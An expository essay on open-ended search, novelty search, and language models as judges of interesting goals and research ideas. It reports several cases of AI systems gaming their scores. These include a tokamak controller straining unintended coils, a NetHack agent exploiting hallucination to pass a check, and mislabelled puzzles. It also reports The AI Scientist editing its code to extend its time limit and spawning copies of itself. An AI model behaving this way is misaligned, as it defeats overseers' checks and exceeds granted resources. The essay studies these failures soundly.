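The group built the best three-, four- and five-legged designs. According to Northwestern University's *These robots are born to run — and never die* (2026), the robots ran over gravel, grass, tree roots, sand, mud and uneven bricks without retraining, and kept moving after losing a leg. Kriegman calls them the first robots to go outdoors after evolving inside a computer. Using one standard module probably helped, because the group could study a single leg and apply what it learned to every body. Sims's creatures could have blocks of almost any size, which gave the search more freedom but would have made building each one a new engineering project.

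### The coils that nobody had ruled out

A design can work outside the simulator and still be one that nobody wants to use. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped fusion machine that uses magnetic coils to confine plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas. In work published in 2022, Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne used reinforcement learning to train a neural network in a simulator, then had it control the coils of a real tokamak. The physicists had spent years refining their own controllers and doubted that this would work.

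The first successful controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, partly by using coils that the physicists had installed for a different purpose. Martin Riedmiller, one of the project's leaders, said in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that the physicists were very surprised it worked at all. They agreed that it was a new control strategy but asked the team never to use it again, because it put so much mechanical strain on the machine that they feared something would eventually break.

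The simulator had modelled the plasma accurately enough, and the controller had achieved what it was scored on. Randomising the settings would not have prevented the problem, and the run would have passed a hardware test that measured only the plasma. No engineer would have used those coils that way, so nobody had thought to forbid it, just as nobody thinks to require a simulated walker to use its feet. The physicists recognised the danger because they knew what the coils were for. The team removed those coils from the controller's options and retrained it, and the new version held the plasma without straining the machine.

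## Picbreeder and novelty search, where the goal cannot be scored in advance

The tokamak controller reached an ordinary goal in a way that alarmed the physicists. A search can also pursue a strange goal if a program can score it, but people can recognise some things, such as a striking picture, only when they see them. Visitors to the website Picbreeder judged the pictures themselves, and the results led the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman to ask whether a search should always aim at its goal.

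### Walking with the feet in the air

Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could adapt quickly to a broken leg. They collected a wide variety of gaits in a simulator beforehand, so that the damaged robot could try a few and settle on one that still worked. To find these gaits, they used MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm that keeps the best candidate it finds for each of many kinds of behaviour.

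The team defined each kind of gait by the share of time that each of the six feet spent on the ground. Rounding each share to one of five levels, for instance, would give 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625 kinds. The program changes a stored gait at random, simulates the result and classifies it. It keeps the new gait if no gait of that kind is stored yet, or if the new one is faster than the stored one.

One kind of gait required that no foot ever touch the ground. Lehman and colleagues report that the team thought this was impossible, but the program found a solution: the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The measurement skipped the first few tenths of a second, which gave the robot time to turn over. This kind of gait was on the list only because the list contained every combination.

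A simulated humanoid did something similar. The standard test for simulated walkers stops each trial when the torso drops below a set height, which saves computing time and makes training more stable. Batra and colleagues removed that rule and ran a quality-diversity search over foot contact. They told Dharna and colleagues that they had expected near-zero foot contact to be unreachable. But the humanoid fell over at once and slid forward on its hips with its torso and hands in the air, a way of moving that the height rule would have cut short.

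Another team used MAP-Elites to make a robot arm move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. In one experiment they disabled the gripper so that it couldn't open, and expected the arm only to push the box around clumsily. The program found ways to force the gripper open by hitting it against the box, and the gripper then held the box firmly.

### How visitors bred a skull

Picbreeder opened in 2008 and closed around 2016. Visitors saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents, and got a new generation of random variations on them. They could repeat this as often as they liked and then publish a picture, and anyone else could continue breeding from it.

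A small neural network draws each picture. It calculates the brightness of each point from the point's horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the centre. Each unit in the network applies a simple mathematical function. A bell curve, for example, has the same value at equal distances to the left and right of its centre, so a pattern built on it is symmetrical. A sine wave produces repeating stripes. The earliest networks had one hidden unit and five connections. Mutations changed the strengths of the connections and sometimes added a connection or a unit, so later pictures could be more intricate.

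Most such networks draw meaningless blobs, but many Picbreeder images are easy to recognise, including faces, cars, butterflies and a penguin. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) used records covering 9,758 published Picbreeder pictures.

The ancestors of Picbreeder images often looked like something else. *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) traces a picture called the Skull through 74 generations. Its ancestors resemble a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and visitors picked them because they liked them, not because they wanted a skull. Stanley, who helped create Picbreeder, was once breeding variations of an alien face when its eyes moved down and began to look like the wheels of a car, and a few generations later the picture had become a car.

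Picbreeder didn't find these pictures on its own in the sense used here, because a person chose the parents in every generation. Visitors also sometimes had a goal. Stanley was presumably trying to get a car once he had noticed the wheels, but by then the picture was already close to one. According to Woolley and Stanley, visitors who set out to breed a flower or a butterfly usually failed, while beginners who chose what they liked often had an appealing picture within 10 to 30 generations.

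### The same pictures as targets

Woolley and Stanley tested what happens when a search aims at such pictures from the start. They made each of six pictures that visitors had bred the target of an automatic search. They kept Picbreeder's algorithm and its way of drawing pictures, but replaced the visitor's choices with a score for how closely a candidate matched the target. The score compared the two pictures' brightness at each of 128 × 128 points, and the change in brightness between neighbouring points.

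They ran the search 20 times for each target, with 150 pictures per generation instead of 15, and allowed 30,000 generations. A run succeeded if it scored above 0.75 out of 1, which corresponded to an average error of 5.75%.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Connections in original network | Successful runs (of 20) | Average generations in successful runs | Average connections in successful runs |
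|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 5 | 14 | 3,774 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 7 | 11 | 3,500 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 16 | 1 | 4,840 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 12 | 0 | – | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 75 | 0 | – | – |
| Skull | 74 | 57 | 0 | – | – |

Only 26 of the 120 runs succeeded, and none of the 60 aimed at the last three pictures did. The successful networks were also larger than the originals. Those that reproduced the Simple picture had an average of 19.5 units instead of 6, and those that reproduced the Crescent had 20.3 instead of 7.

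The algorithm is unlikely to be why the runs failed, because it had already produced all six pictures. The Skull's 74 generations contained about 1,100 pictures, while each failed run tried 4.5 million. The score also worked when Woolley and Stanley supplied the right wiring for the Simple picture. The search then only had to adjust five connection strengths, and 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

The comparison flatters Picbreeder. Woolley and Stanley chose the Skull because somebody had already found it, and the 74 generations don't include the breeding that led nowhere. Someone wins the lottery most weeks, but anyone who names the winner in advance will almost certainly be wrong. Woolley and Stanley largely accept this. They say that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the Skull again on purpose, and that Picbreeder's steady supply of interesting pictures matters more. This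 is a good defence of Picbreeder, but it doesn't help anyone who needs one particular thing, as NASA needed an antenna.

### When progress points the wrong way

Woolley and Stanley blame the failures on what researchers call deception, which occurs when a score leads the search away from the steps it needs. Lehman and Stanley's example is a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around your fingers when you pull them apart. To get free, you must first push them together, which looks like moving away from the goal.

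One Picbreeder visitor bred a picture called the Eye in 12 generations. For about the first seven, the pictures looked nothing like an eye, so a score for resemblance would have rejected them. The one automatic run that succeeded took 4,840 generations, and its intermediate pictures did resemble the Eye. Woolley and Stanley conclude that a more accurate measure of resemblance would make the problem worse, because it would penalise the useful early pictures more heavily.

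They also think deception explains the oversized networks, because a score for resemblance rewards small fixes to parts of the picture, and each fix adds a little structure until the result is a patchwork. Their results only partly fit this explanation. The final networks they show, which come from half of the runs, all have between 15 and 34 connections, whatever the target. Those for the failed copies of the Skull have 22 to 29, about half as many as the original. The algorithm seems to have produced networks of roughly one size, which was too large for the easy pictures and too small for the hard ones, so its settings may be partly responsible.

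*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* claims that the more ambitious a goal is, the less its score helps a search reach it. That is plausible for a goal many steps away, but it isn't always true. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman with a score that recorded only wins and losses. Because it played against itself, it always had an opponent of about its own strength, so a slight improvement brought slightly more wins.

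Gradient descent, another kind of search, can reach the Skull directly. It is the standard training method in modern AI, and it adjusts every connection in a network at once in the direction that reduces the error. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used it to train a network to draw a copy that looks identical to the original. The method failed on the original's irregular wiring but worked after they rearranged the network into regular layers. Whether a target is deceptive therefore depends on the search and the representation as well as on the target.

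### Two networks that draw one skull

The two skull networks produce the same picture in very different ways. Kumar and colleagues drew each unit's output as a picture to see how each network builds up the skull. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and lasts, and separate units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing the strength of one connection opens the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained copy, the two sides match only in the final layer, and changing any one connection produces a meaningless distortion.

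Kumar and colleagues call the first kind of organisation "unified factored" and the second "fractured entangled". They compare the second to software in which a programmer has pasted the same instructions into many places. They suspect that large language models have the same fault, and point out that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese.

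Two papers from November 2026 continue this work. *Are UFOs Real?* examines Picbreeder's butterfly and a copy trained by gradient descent. The copy's internal patterns are asymmetrical and don't follow the butterfly's main features. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* uses pairs of networks with identical output to study catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. According to the title, the Picbreeder kind of network resists this forgetting better.

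These comparisons don't show that the lack of a fixed target made the difference. The Picbreeder networks also grew from tiny ones, and people chose which ones would breed. If most random changes to a network ruined its picture, visitors would have had few good offspring to choose from and would probably have moved on to another network. Picbreeder therefore favoured networks that could change without ruining their pictures, whether or not anyone had a target. All of these networks are very small and draw one picture each, so they are weak evidence about language models.

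### Rewarding whatever is new

The car that came from an alien face gave Stanley the idea for novelty search, which ignores the goal and rewards behaviour unlike anything found so far. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested it on simulated robots in a maze. Each robot had sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal, and a small neural network to steer it. The search worked as follows:

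1. Let each robot drive for a fixed time, and record where it stops.
2. Calculate how far that point is from the nearest points where other robots stopped. This includes the current population and an archive of earlier robots.
3. Add the robot to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
4. Breed from the most novel robots, and repeat.

A program also checks whether any robot has stopped within five units of the goal, but only to decide when to end the search. The formula for novelty is

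novelty of *x* = (d<sub>1</sub> + d<sub>2</sub> + … + d<sub>k</sub>) / *k*

where d<sub>1</sub> to d<sub>k</sub> are the distances from *x* to its *k* nearest neighbours. Lehman and Stanley set *k* to 15 and used squared distances. With *k* = 3, a robot whose nearest neighbours stopped 1, 2 and 2 units away has a novelty of (1 + 4 + 4) / 3 = 3. If they stopped 10, 11 and 12 units away, its novelty is about 122.

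For comparison, Lehman and Stanley ran the same algorithm with each robot scored on its final straight-line distance to the goal, and again with parents chosen at random. The hard maze had dead ends close to the goal, and the correct route first led away from the goal.

| What the search rewarded | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
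| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Nothing (random parents) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, aiming at the goal was no better than choosing parents at random. Even in the medium maze, it took three times as many trials as novelty search. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) repeated the novelty search and solved the hard maze in 48 of 50 runs, but solved two harder mazes in only 39 and 24 runs.

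Novelty search escapes dead ends because once many robots have stopped in one, any other robot that stops there gets a low novelty score for ending up close to them. In a closed maze, the search eventually runs out of new places to reach other than the goal. It doesn't have to try every possible network, because, as *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) points out, many different networks produce the same behaviour.

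Novelty search also helped a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Lehman and Stanley defined the robot's behaviour by its position at each second. Over 50 runs, the best robots from novelty search travelled an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for robots scored on distance. The longest distance was 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with distance scoring. Scoring distance can reward falling as far as possible, as it did with Sims's creatures. Novelty search rewards each way of falling only until it becomes familiar, and after that a robot has to stay up longer to do anything new.

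### Choosing which differences count

The maze results may show only that straight-line distance was a bad score. If the score had measured the length of the remaining route through the corridors, robots in the dead ends would have scored badly. Lehman and Stanley answer that writing such a score requires knowing the route, and that nobody knows the route to an ambitious goal.

*Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) gets around this by dividing the maze into areas, treating the reward earned in each area as a separate objective, and selecting robots that do well on different objectives. With 16 or 64 objectives, this method beat MAP-Elites without explicitly rewarding diversity. But giving each area its own objective also encourages robots to spread out, so the result is weaker evidence for relying on objectives alone than the title suggests.

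Novelty search still depends on a person to decide which differences count. Lehman and Stanley compared robots by where they stopped because they knew the task was to reach a place. If they had compared them by how often they turned left, the search could have kept finding new ways of turning left. *Agent Spaces* (2021) argues that this subjective choice undermines the method. It notes that Lehman and Stanley embrace the choice, saying that people must make it separately for each problem.

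Lehman and Stanley tested how much the choice of measure matters. Recording 200 positions along each robot's path instead of only the last one made no significant difference. Dividing the maze into only 16 squares and treating all robots in a square as identical made the search about three times slower, but it still worked. The search did much worse when they compared robots only by distance from the goal, solving the maze in 11 of 40 runs. That measure gives the same value to a robot in a dead end and one equally far from the goal on the real route. A crude measure is therefore good enough if it distinguishes dead ends from the real route.

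Novelty search fails when there is too much space to explore. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, robots could drive into the empty area outside and stop somewhere new every time. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. They reply that aiming at the goal did no better, solving it in 2 of 100, but this is a weak defence of a method that failed 95 times. Their more useful suggestion is to reject any candidate that doesn't meet a minimum requirement, much as natural selection eliminates organisms that can't reproduce. For the open maze, a person could require robots to stay inside, but choosing that rule would again take knowledge of the problem.

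Novelty search also doesn't select for improvements to a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley suggest refining the solution with an ordinary score, and Jean-Baptiste Mouret got more precise solutions to the maze by rewarding both novelty and closeness to the goal. Lehman and Stanley don't claim that novelty search is better in general, although they end with the advice that "to achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them". The maze supports the narrower claim that it can help to stop scoring candidates by their closeness to the goal. Someone still has to know the goal well enough to choose a useful measure of difference and to recognise success.

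### Flowers, waves and noise

Some differences are new every time but never matter. Peter Whidden trained a reinforcement learning agent to play Pokémon Red, a video game where a player may need tens of thousands of actions to earn a major reward. To encourage exploration, he rewarded the agent whenever the screen didn't closely match any in a stored collection of earlier screens.

This worked well at first, and the agent soon left the starting room. Then it stopped exploring and stayed in a part of the first town with animated flowers, rippling water and characters walking about. Their movements kept producing new combinations on the screen, so the agent got more reward by standing there than by travelling to the next town. Whidden fixed this by requiring a screen to differ more before it counted as new.

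Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem, because a television showing random static would hold such an agent's attention forever. Whidden's fix worked because the animations changed the screen less than a new place did, but static would change the whole screen and so pass any threshold. Dharna and colleagues consider giving the agent a description of the screen instead of the raw image, so that a flower would count as the same thing wherever it appeared. They warn, however, that the agent might then find meaningless variety in the descriptions.

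Pictures have the same problem. *Limbomorphs* (2026) presents Gifbreeder, a successor to Picbreeder in which people breed short animations. It notes that a three-second video picked at random from all possible ones is almost always complete noise. Any two images of noise differ at nearly every point, so a novelty search that compared images point by point could collect noise forever. Picbreeder's visitors avoided this without a formula because they didn't find noise interesting.

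Lehman and Stanley recognised this gap in their own method. After a robot has reached the goal, novelty search can keep evolving more complex robots that stop in slightly different places, and the researchers admit that people would find the results underwhelming. They left later research to work out what makes a new behaviour interesting. One option is to let people choose, and the 2012 paper on stepping stones combined novelty search with human selection. Another is to let an AI model that has learned from human pictures and writing choose, as Earle and colleagues did when they replaced Picbreeder's visitors with such models.

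## Language models that judge what is interesting and choose goals

Novelty search still required people to choose which differences count and to notice worthwhile results. Language models have learned from a great deal of writing about what people find interesting, so researchers have tried using them for both tasks and for deciding what to look for.

### Tasks worth learning

*OMNI* (2023), short for "Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness", describes a way to choose training tasks for a reinforcement learning agent when there are more tasks than it can practise. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who devised novelty search, helped write it.

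One existing method chooses tasks by learning progress, meaning how fast the agent's success rate is changing. If the agent used to collect wood in 20% of its attempts and now does so in 35%, the program gives it more practice at collecting wood. The program mostly skips tasks the agent always completes or always fails, because its success rate on them isn't changing. But collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four can each count as a separate task with its own learning progress. An agent can waste its training on these, much as Whidden's Pokémon agent wasted its time on flowers and rippling water.

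OMNI adds a language model as a second filter. The program prompts the model with the tasks the agent already does well, and the model judges which of the others would be interesting to learn next. The agent then practises mainly the tasks that are both learnable and interesting. In tests, agents trained this way did better than agents whose tasks were picked at random or by learning progress alone.

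In one of the test worlds, a simple game resembling Minecraft, the researchers had deliberately added near-duplicates to the list of tasks. The result therefore shows that the model can recognise tasks that people already know are dull. This ability saves a lot of work when the list is long, but the result doesn't show that the model would notice an interesting task that people had overlooked.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) does away with the list. A language model invents each task and writes the code for a simulated world in which a robot can attempt it, for example by crossing a broken bridge. It works as follows:

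1. The program picks a few related tasks from an archive of earlier ones, and the model uses them to propose a new task.
2. The model writes the code for the world and for checking whether the robot has succeeded.
3. The program finds the most similar tasks in the archive, and a model judges whether the new one is interesting by comparison, for instance because it is surprising or worthwhile.
4. If it is, the robot trains on the task, and the task joins the archive.

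The system needs the third step because the model can't read the whole archive at once when it proposes a task. The step also relies on judging ideas, which is often easier than having good ones. The paper compares this to how researchers get ideas from a handful of earlier works and then search the literature to check that they are new. The full system produced more varied tasks than versions that lacked the archive or chose by learning progress alone.

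People still chose the robot and the physics simulator for OMNI-EPIC, but they didn't have to define "interesting" or write down the tasks. It therefore automates more of the human work than any of the evolutionary searches did.

### The model that turned every story into a wedding

A model's judgement can look sensible until another program is trained to score well on it. In a well-known example, Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI trained a text model to continue stories, scoring it by a second model's estimate of how positive the text was. The team trained the text model too hard, and it began to steer every story to a wedding party. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a blog post that recounts this from a conversation with Christiano, says that the transitions usually made sense. In at least one case, though, the model ended the story with a section break and began another one about a wedding.

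Christiano suspected that the scoring model was a weak judge that was simply more confident about weddings than about other happy events. A tiny difference of this kind is enough. Training usually includes a penalty for straying from the original model, and at the best balance between score and penalty

new odds = original odds × e<sup>(difference in score) / β</sup>

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a story is originally ten times as likely to end with a lost dog coming home as with a wedding, and the judge gives the dog 0.95 and the wedding 0.98. If β is 0.1, the wedding's odds rise only from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 7. If β is 0.003, they rise to about 2,200 to 1. The judge's opinion is the same in both cases, and there is nothing very wrong with it. Most people would agree that weddings are happy.

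Dharna and colleagues also describe ACES, a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The aim was to fill an archive with puzzles for every combination of skills. In a test that started from only three puzzles, the first model began adding code comments that falsely listed extra skills as necessary. The second model copied these skills into its labels, so the archive filled up with simple puzzles labelled as more demanding than they were. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code, without the comments.

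Another system, Rainbow Teaming, searched for prompts that would make a chatbot give unsafe answers. It found prompts so strange that the model judging the answers wrongly labeled safe answers unsafe. Judging worked better when the model compared two answers than when it scored one.

OMNI-EPIC has some protection against this. It doesn't train the task-proposing model to get the judge's approval, and the robot has to succeed in a simulated world regardless of any claims about the task. A system that ran much longer, or that rewarded the proposing model for each accepted task, would have more chances to find tasks the judge overrates.

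Better judgement can also help a search find loopholes elsewhere. Martin Klissarov and colleagues used a language model's judgements of progress to reward an agent playing NetHack, a game set in a dungeon full of monsters. The test was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The agent passed in 40% of games, far more often than earlier methods. It did so by staying on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mold that causes hallucinations. Monsters then appeared to change shape at random, and when one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the test counted the agent as having reached the Oracle. Earlier agents had never found this trick, and the researchers suspected that those agents hadn't explored well enough.

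### Choosing between research proposals

Research is a harder test of taste because a proposal can be new and feasible but still not worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could choose between AI safety research proposals the way experienced researchers do.

Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write the proposals. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Before the discussion, the estimated agreement between researchers was only 53%, when chance would give 50%. After the discussion, it rose to 68% when the researchers also said they were strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

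The best model, Fable 5, chose the experts' favourite in 60% of these pairs. With so few pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of trials, so this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models may have given too much weight to how closely each proposal stuck to it.

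Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol performed near chance, even though they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues say that 92 pairs are too few to show much about how the models rank, and they think future models could close the gap with people.

The gap between 60% and 77% accuracy matters more than it seems to when a judge must pick one proposal from the thousand a model can write in a night. Suppose 1,024 proposals enter a knockout tournament, and the judge prefers the better of any two with a fixed probability. The best proposal has to win ten rounds, which happens about 7% of the time if the judge is right 77% of the time, but only 0.6% of the time if it is right 60% of the time. Picking at random would select the best proposal 0.1% of the time. Real judges should do better when one proposal is obviously superior, and worse when two are close. Asking the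 same model again wouldn't help much if it kept making the same mistake.

One commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The commenter estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and couldn't search the web. These limits could explain some of the low scores, but they affected both sides, and ten minutes is probably more than many real proposals get.

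Models do much better when somebody else has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model or person decided which experiments to run, and the same coding agent ran them all, so programming skill made no difference. The score was the amount of computing needed to reach a given result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt at each problem, though the uncertainty is wide (1.15 to 4.37).

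Sherburn defines research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but TasteVal leaves out picking problems. Many comparisons of people with models leave it out too. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, for example, had researchers and three models write plans for eight physics projects that experts had already conceived. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) proposes a similar division of work for AI safety, in which models would take the tasks that have a metric to improve and people would decide which metrics are worth improving and why.

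### The AI Scientist's questions

In 2024, researchers at the company Sakana AI and the universities of Oxford and British Columbia built The AI Scientist, a system that picks its own research questions. People give it working code on a machine learning topic. It then proposes related ideas, changes the code to test them, runs the experiments, and writes a paper, which another part of the system reviews. According to Dharna and colleagues, it produced hundreds of papers in a week.

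One of these papers was about "grokking", in which a neural network first memorises its training examples and only much later, suddenly, starts getting new ones right. The AI Scientist proposed tracking the network's Kolmogorov complexity during this change. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so a network that has found a general rule should be simpler than one that has memorised every case. Months later, Branton DeMoss and colleagues independently published *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, which explored essentially the same idea in more depth and executed it better.

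Jeff Clune, who worked on The AI Scientist, compared this to convergent evolution. Both the people and the program had started from the same published knowledge and reached the same idea. The match is good evidence that the program can produce an idea that specialists consider worth months of work. It isn't evidence of an unusual goal, because people were about to think of it anyway. It is also one match picked from hundreds of papers, and somebody would have to go through the rest to know how often the program produces good ideas.

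The researchers had limited each experiment to two hours. When one took too long, the program edited the code to extend the limit to four hours instead of making the code faster. In another run, it changed the code so that the script kept starting new copies of itself until it crashed. The program had some choice over its questions but was not meant to control its computing budget, which it changed anyway.

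### Ideas before and after the work

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared a language model's research ideas with those of human experts. More than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language, took part. Forty-nine of them each wrote up an idea on one of seven topics, and a language model generated ideas on the same topics. The team put all the write-ups into a similar style so that reviewers couldn't identify the source from the prose. Seventy-nine researchers then scored the ideas from 1 to 10.

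| Source of the ideas | Novelty | Excitement | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.84 | 4.55 | 6.61 |
| Model | 5.64 | 5.19 | 6.34 |
| Model, with a person choosing the best | 5.81 | 5.46 | 6.44 |

Reviewers judged the model's ideas significantly more novel than the experts' ideas, and perhaps slightly less feasible. The experts' ideas probably weren't their best. Most experts had thought of their idea on the spot for the study, and on average they ranked it around the middle of the ideas they usually have.

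The model was also much more repetitive than these scores suggest. Si and colleagues had it generate 4,000 ideas for each topic, and all but about 200 were near-duplicates of others. Reviewers saw only a few ideas per topic, so they couldn't notice the repetition, and an idea could seem fresh to them even if the model would suggest it to anyone who asked.

In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned ideas from the first study to 43 researchers. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out an idea and wrote a short paper about it. New reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas now scored higher on many measures.

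Forty-three projects are too few to settle which source is better, but the larger fall is hard to explain away because the researchers didn't choose their ideas. The model was apparently better at writing ideas that sound promising than ideas that work. This is a milder version of the wedding party problem, since a proposal's appeal to reviewers is also a proxy for whether the idea works.

Si and colleagues' finding that experts' opinions of untested proposals can favour the wrong ideas also complicates the results from *TASTE*, which used such opinions as the right answers. A model that disagrees with the experts 40% of the time may have poor taste, or it may sometimes be right. Finding out would require carrying out the proposals, which would take about 100 hours each.

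### One metaphor for time

Asking several models instead of one may add little variety. Liwei Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), using open-ended questions that people had put to chatbots. In one test, they asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver".

The researchers also measured how similar answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. For 79% of the questions, answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair, so changing the model made little difference. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may give more varied answers. But anyone who uses a committee of models to judge what is interesting should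 check whether the models' judgments are independent.

A common explanation for why language models lean towards the conventional is that they learned from what people wrote. People have compared time to a river for thousands of years, so a system trained to predict their writing will make the same comparison. On this view, a model is a poor source of goals that nobody has thought of. It can recombine existing ideas, as the models in *Agentic Architect* did when they designed parts of processors, and it can arrive at an idea a few months before the specialists. Franceschelli and Musolesi rely on the same premise when they argue that such agents can't change a field's rules.

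There is good evidence that this explanation is incomplete. A model trained only to predict text often gives much more varied answers than the same kind of model after a company has trained it to be helpful. *Mysteries of mode collapse* compared two of OpenAI's older models by asking each for a random whole number between 0 and 100. The one trained mainly to predict text, davinci, spread its answers fairly evenly, though it gave 42 slightly more often. The answers from the one trained to follow instructions, text-davinci-002, were heavily skewed toward 97. Both had learned from human writing, so most of the difference must have come from the later training.

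It is less clear which part of the later training causes the narrowing. The post originally blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings train a scoring model like the one that gave weddings high scores. Its author later learned that text-davinci-002 probably hadn't been trained this way. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* then reported that a later model that was trained with RLHF didn't show the same narrowness, and that such models sometimes gave more varied answers than models without this training. So training on people's preferences doesn't inevitably narrow a model's answers, and companies could presumably train for variety if they wanted it.

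Prompts can recover some of the variety too. *Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that text-davinci-002 spread its choices much more evenly when prompted to imitate a computer running a random-number program. The model had also seemed unable to describe the shapes of letters, and kept producing similar combinations of rectangles and lines. Given a few examples that described each letter in a different way, it described letters fairly accurately.

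Search can go further than prompting because it can keep a record of what it has already found. OMNI-EPIC's archive stops the model from proposing the same task twice, just as novelty search's archive removed the reward for returning to a familiar dead end. A model asked for a metaphor about time in 50 separate conversations has no record of its earlier answers. If it could see them and had to make each new one different, it would soon have to compare time to something other than a river.

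Goals need to be worth pursuing as well as varied. Suppose a model proposes a valuable and unfamiliar research question once in 10,000 attempts. Generating 10,000 questions costs little and gives a 63% chance of getting at least one. Picking it out is harder, and this is probably where training on human writing hurts most. A model judging the questions has learned what people find interesting, so it may rank a question low because nobody has shown interest in it.

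That makes the idea difficult to test, because the people running the test have the same limitation. Researchers could get around this by training a model only on writing from before a certain date, having it propose and rank research questions, and checking which ones people later took up. The grokking paper was an accidental test of this kind, with one success and no record of the failures. Even a careful version of this test would only identify goals that people later came to share.

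The examples so far suggest that models are better at finding unusual methods than at choosing unusual goals. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis found algorithms that most specialists had thought impossible, but the hypothesis was a famous target. Architect Labs' agents based a processor on a neglected idea from 1990, but people had asked for a processor. In these cases the models could use a checker or a simulator to test whether the unusual method worked. A model has no comparable test when it chooses a goal, which fits the contrast between models' results on *TasteVal* and on *TASTE*.

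### When solving a problem stops being a sign of understanding

Mathematicians have long used famous unsolved problems as a proxy for interesting work. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they say "solving problems is only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

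Solving famous problems used to be a good proxy for advancing mathematical understanding. A solution almost always required a new insight, which other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying until students could learn it. A system that produces a correct proof without passing on the insight solves the problem but doesn't advance understanding. The medallists fear that companies will produce true-or-false answers faster than anyone can absorb them, using up the problems that used to lead people to new ideas. They add that years of training are supposed to teach people to formulate new questions as well as answer old ones.

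Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages by many authors, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Interpreting what an AI system produces may take many mathematicians working together, and Nguyen doesn't think that is necessarily a fault.

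Both sides can cite the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI's first version of the proof was almost unreadable, which is the medallists' complaint, but people soon found simpler proofs. However, specialists had a strong reason to study OpenAI's proof, because hundreds of papers had relied on the hypothesis. Most of the 372 problems that OpenAI's models solved in October won't get that much attention. Somebody has to decide which of those proofs are worth a month of a mathematician's time, and the evidence from *TASTE* suggests that language models can't yet give reliable advice on that.
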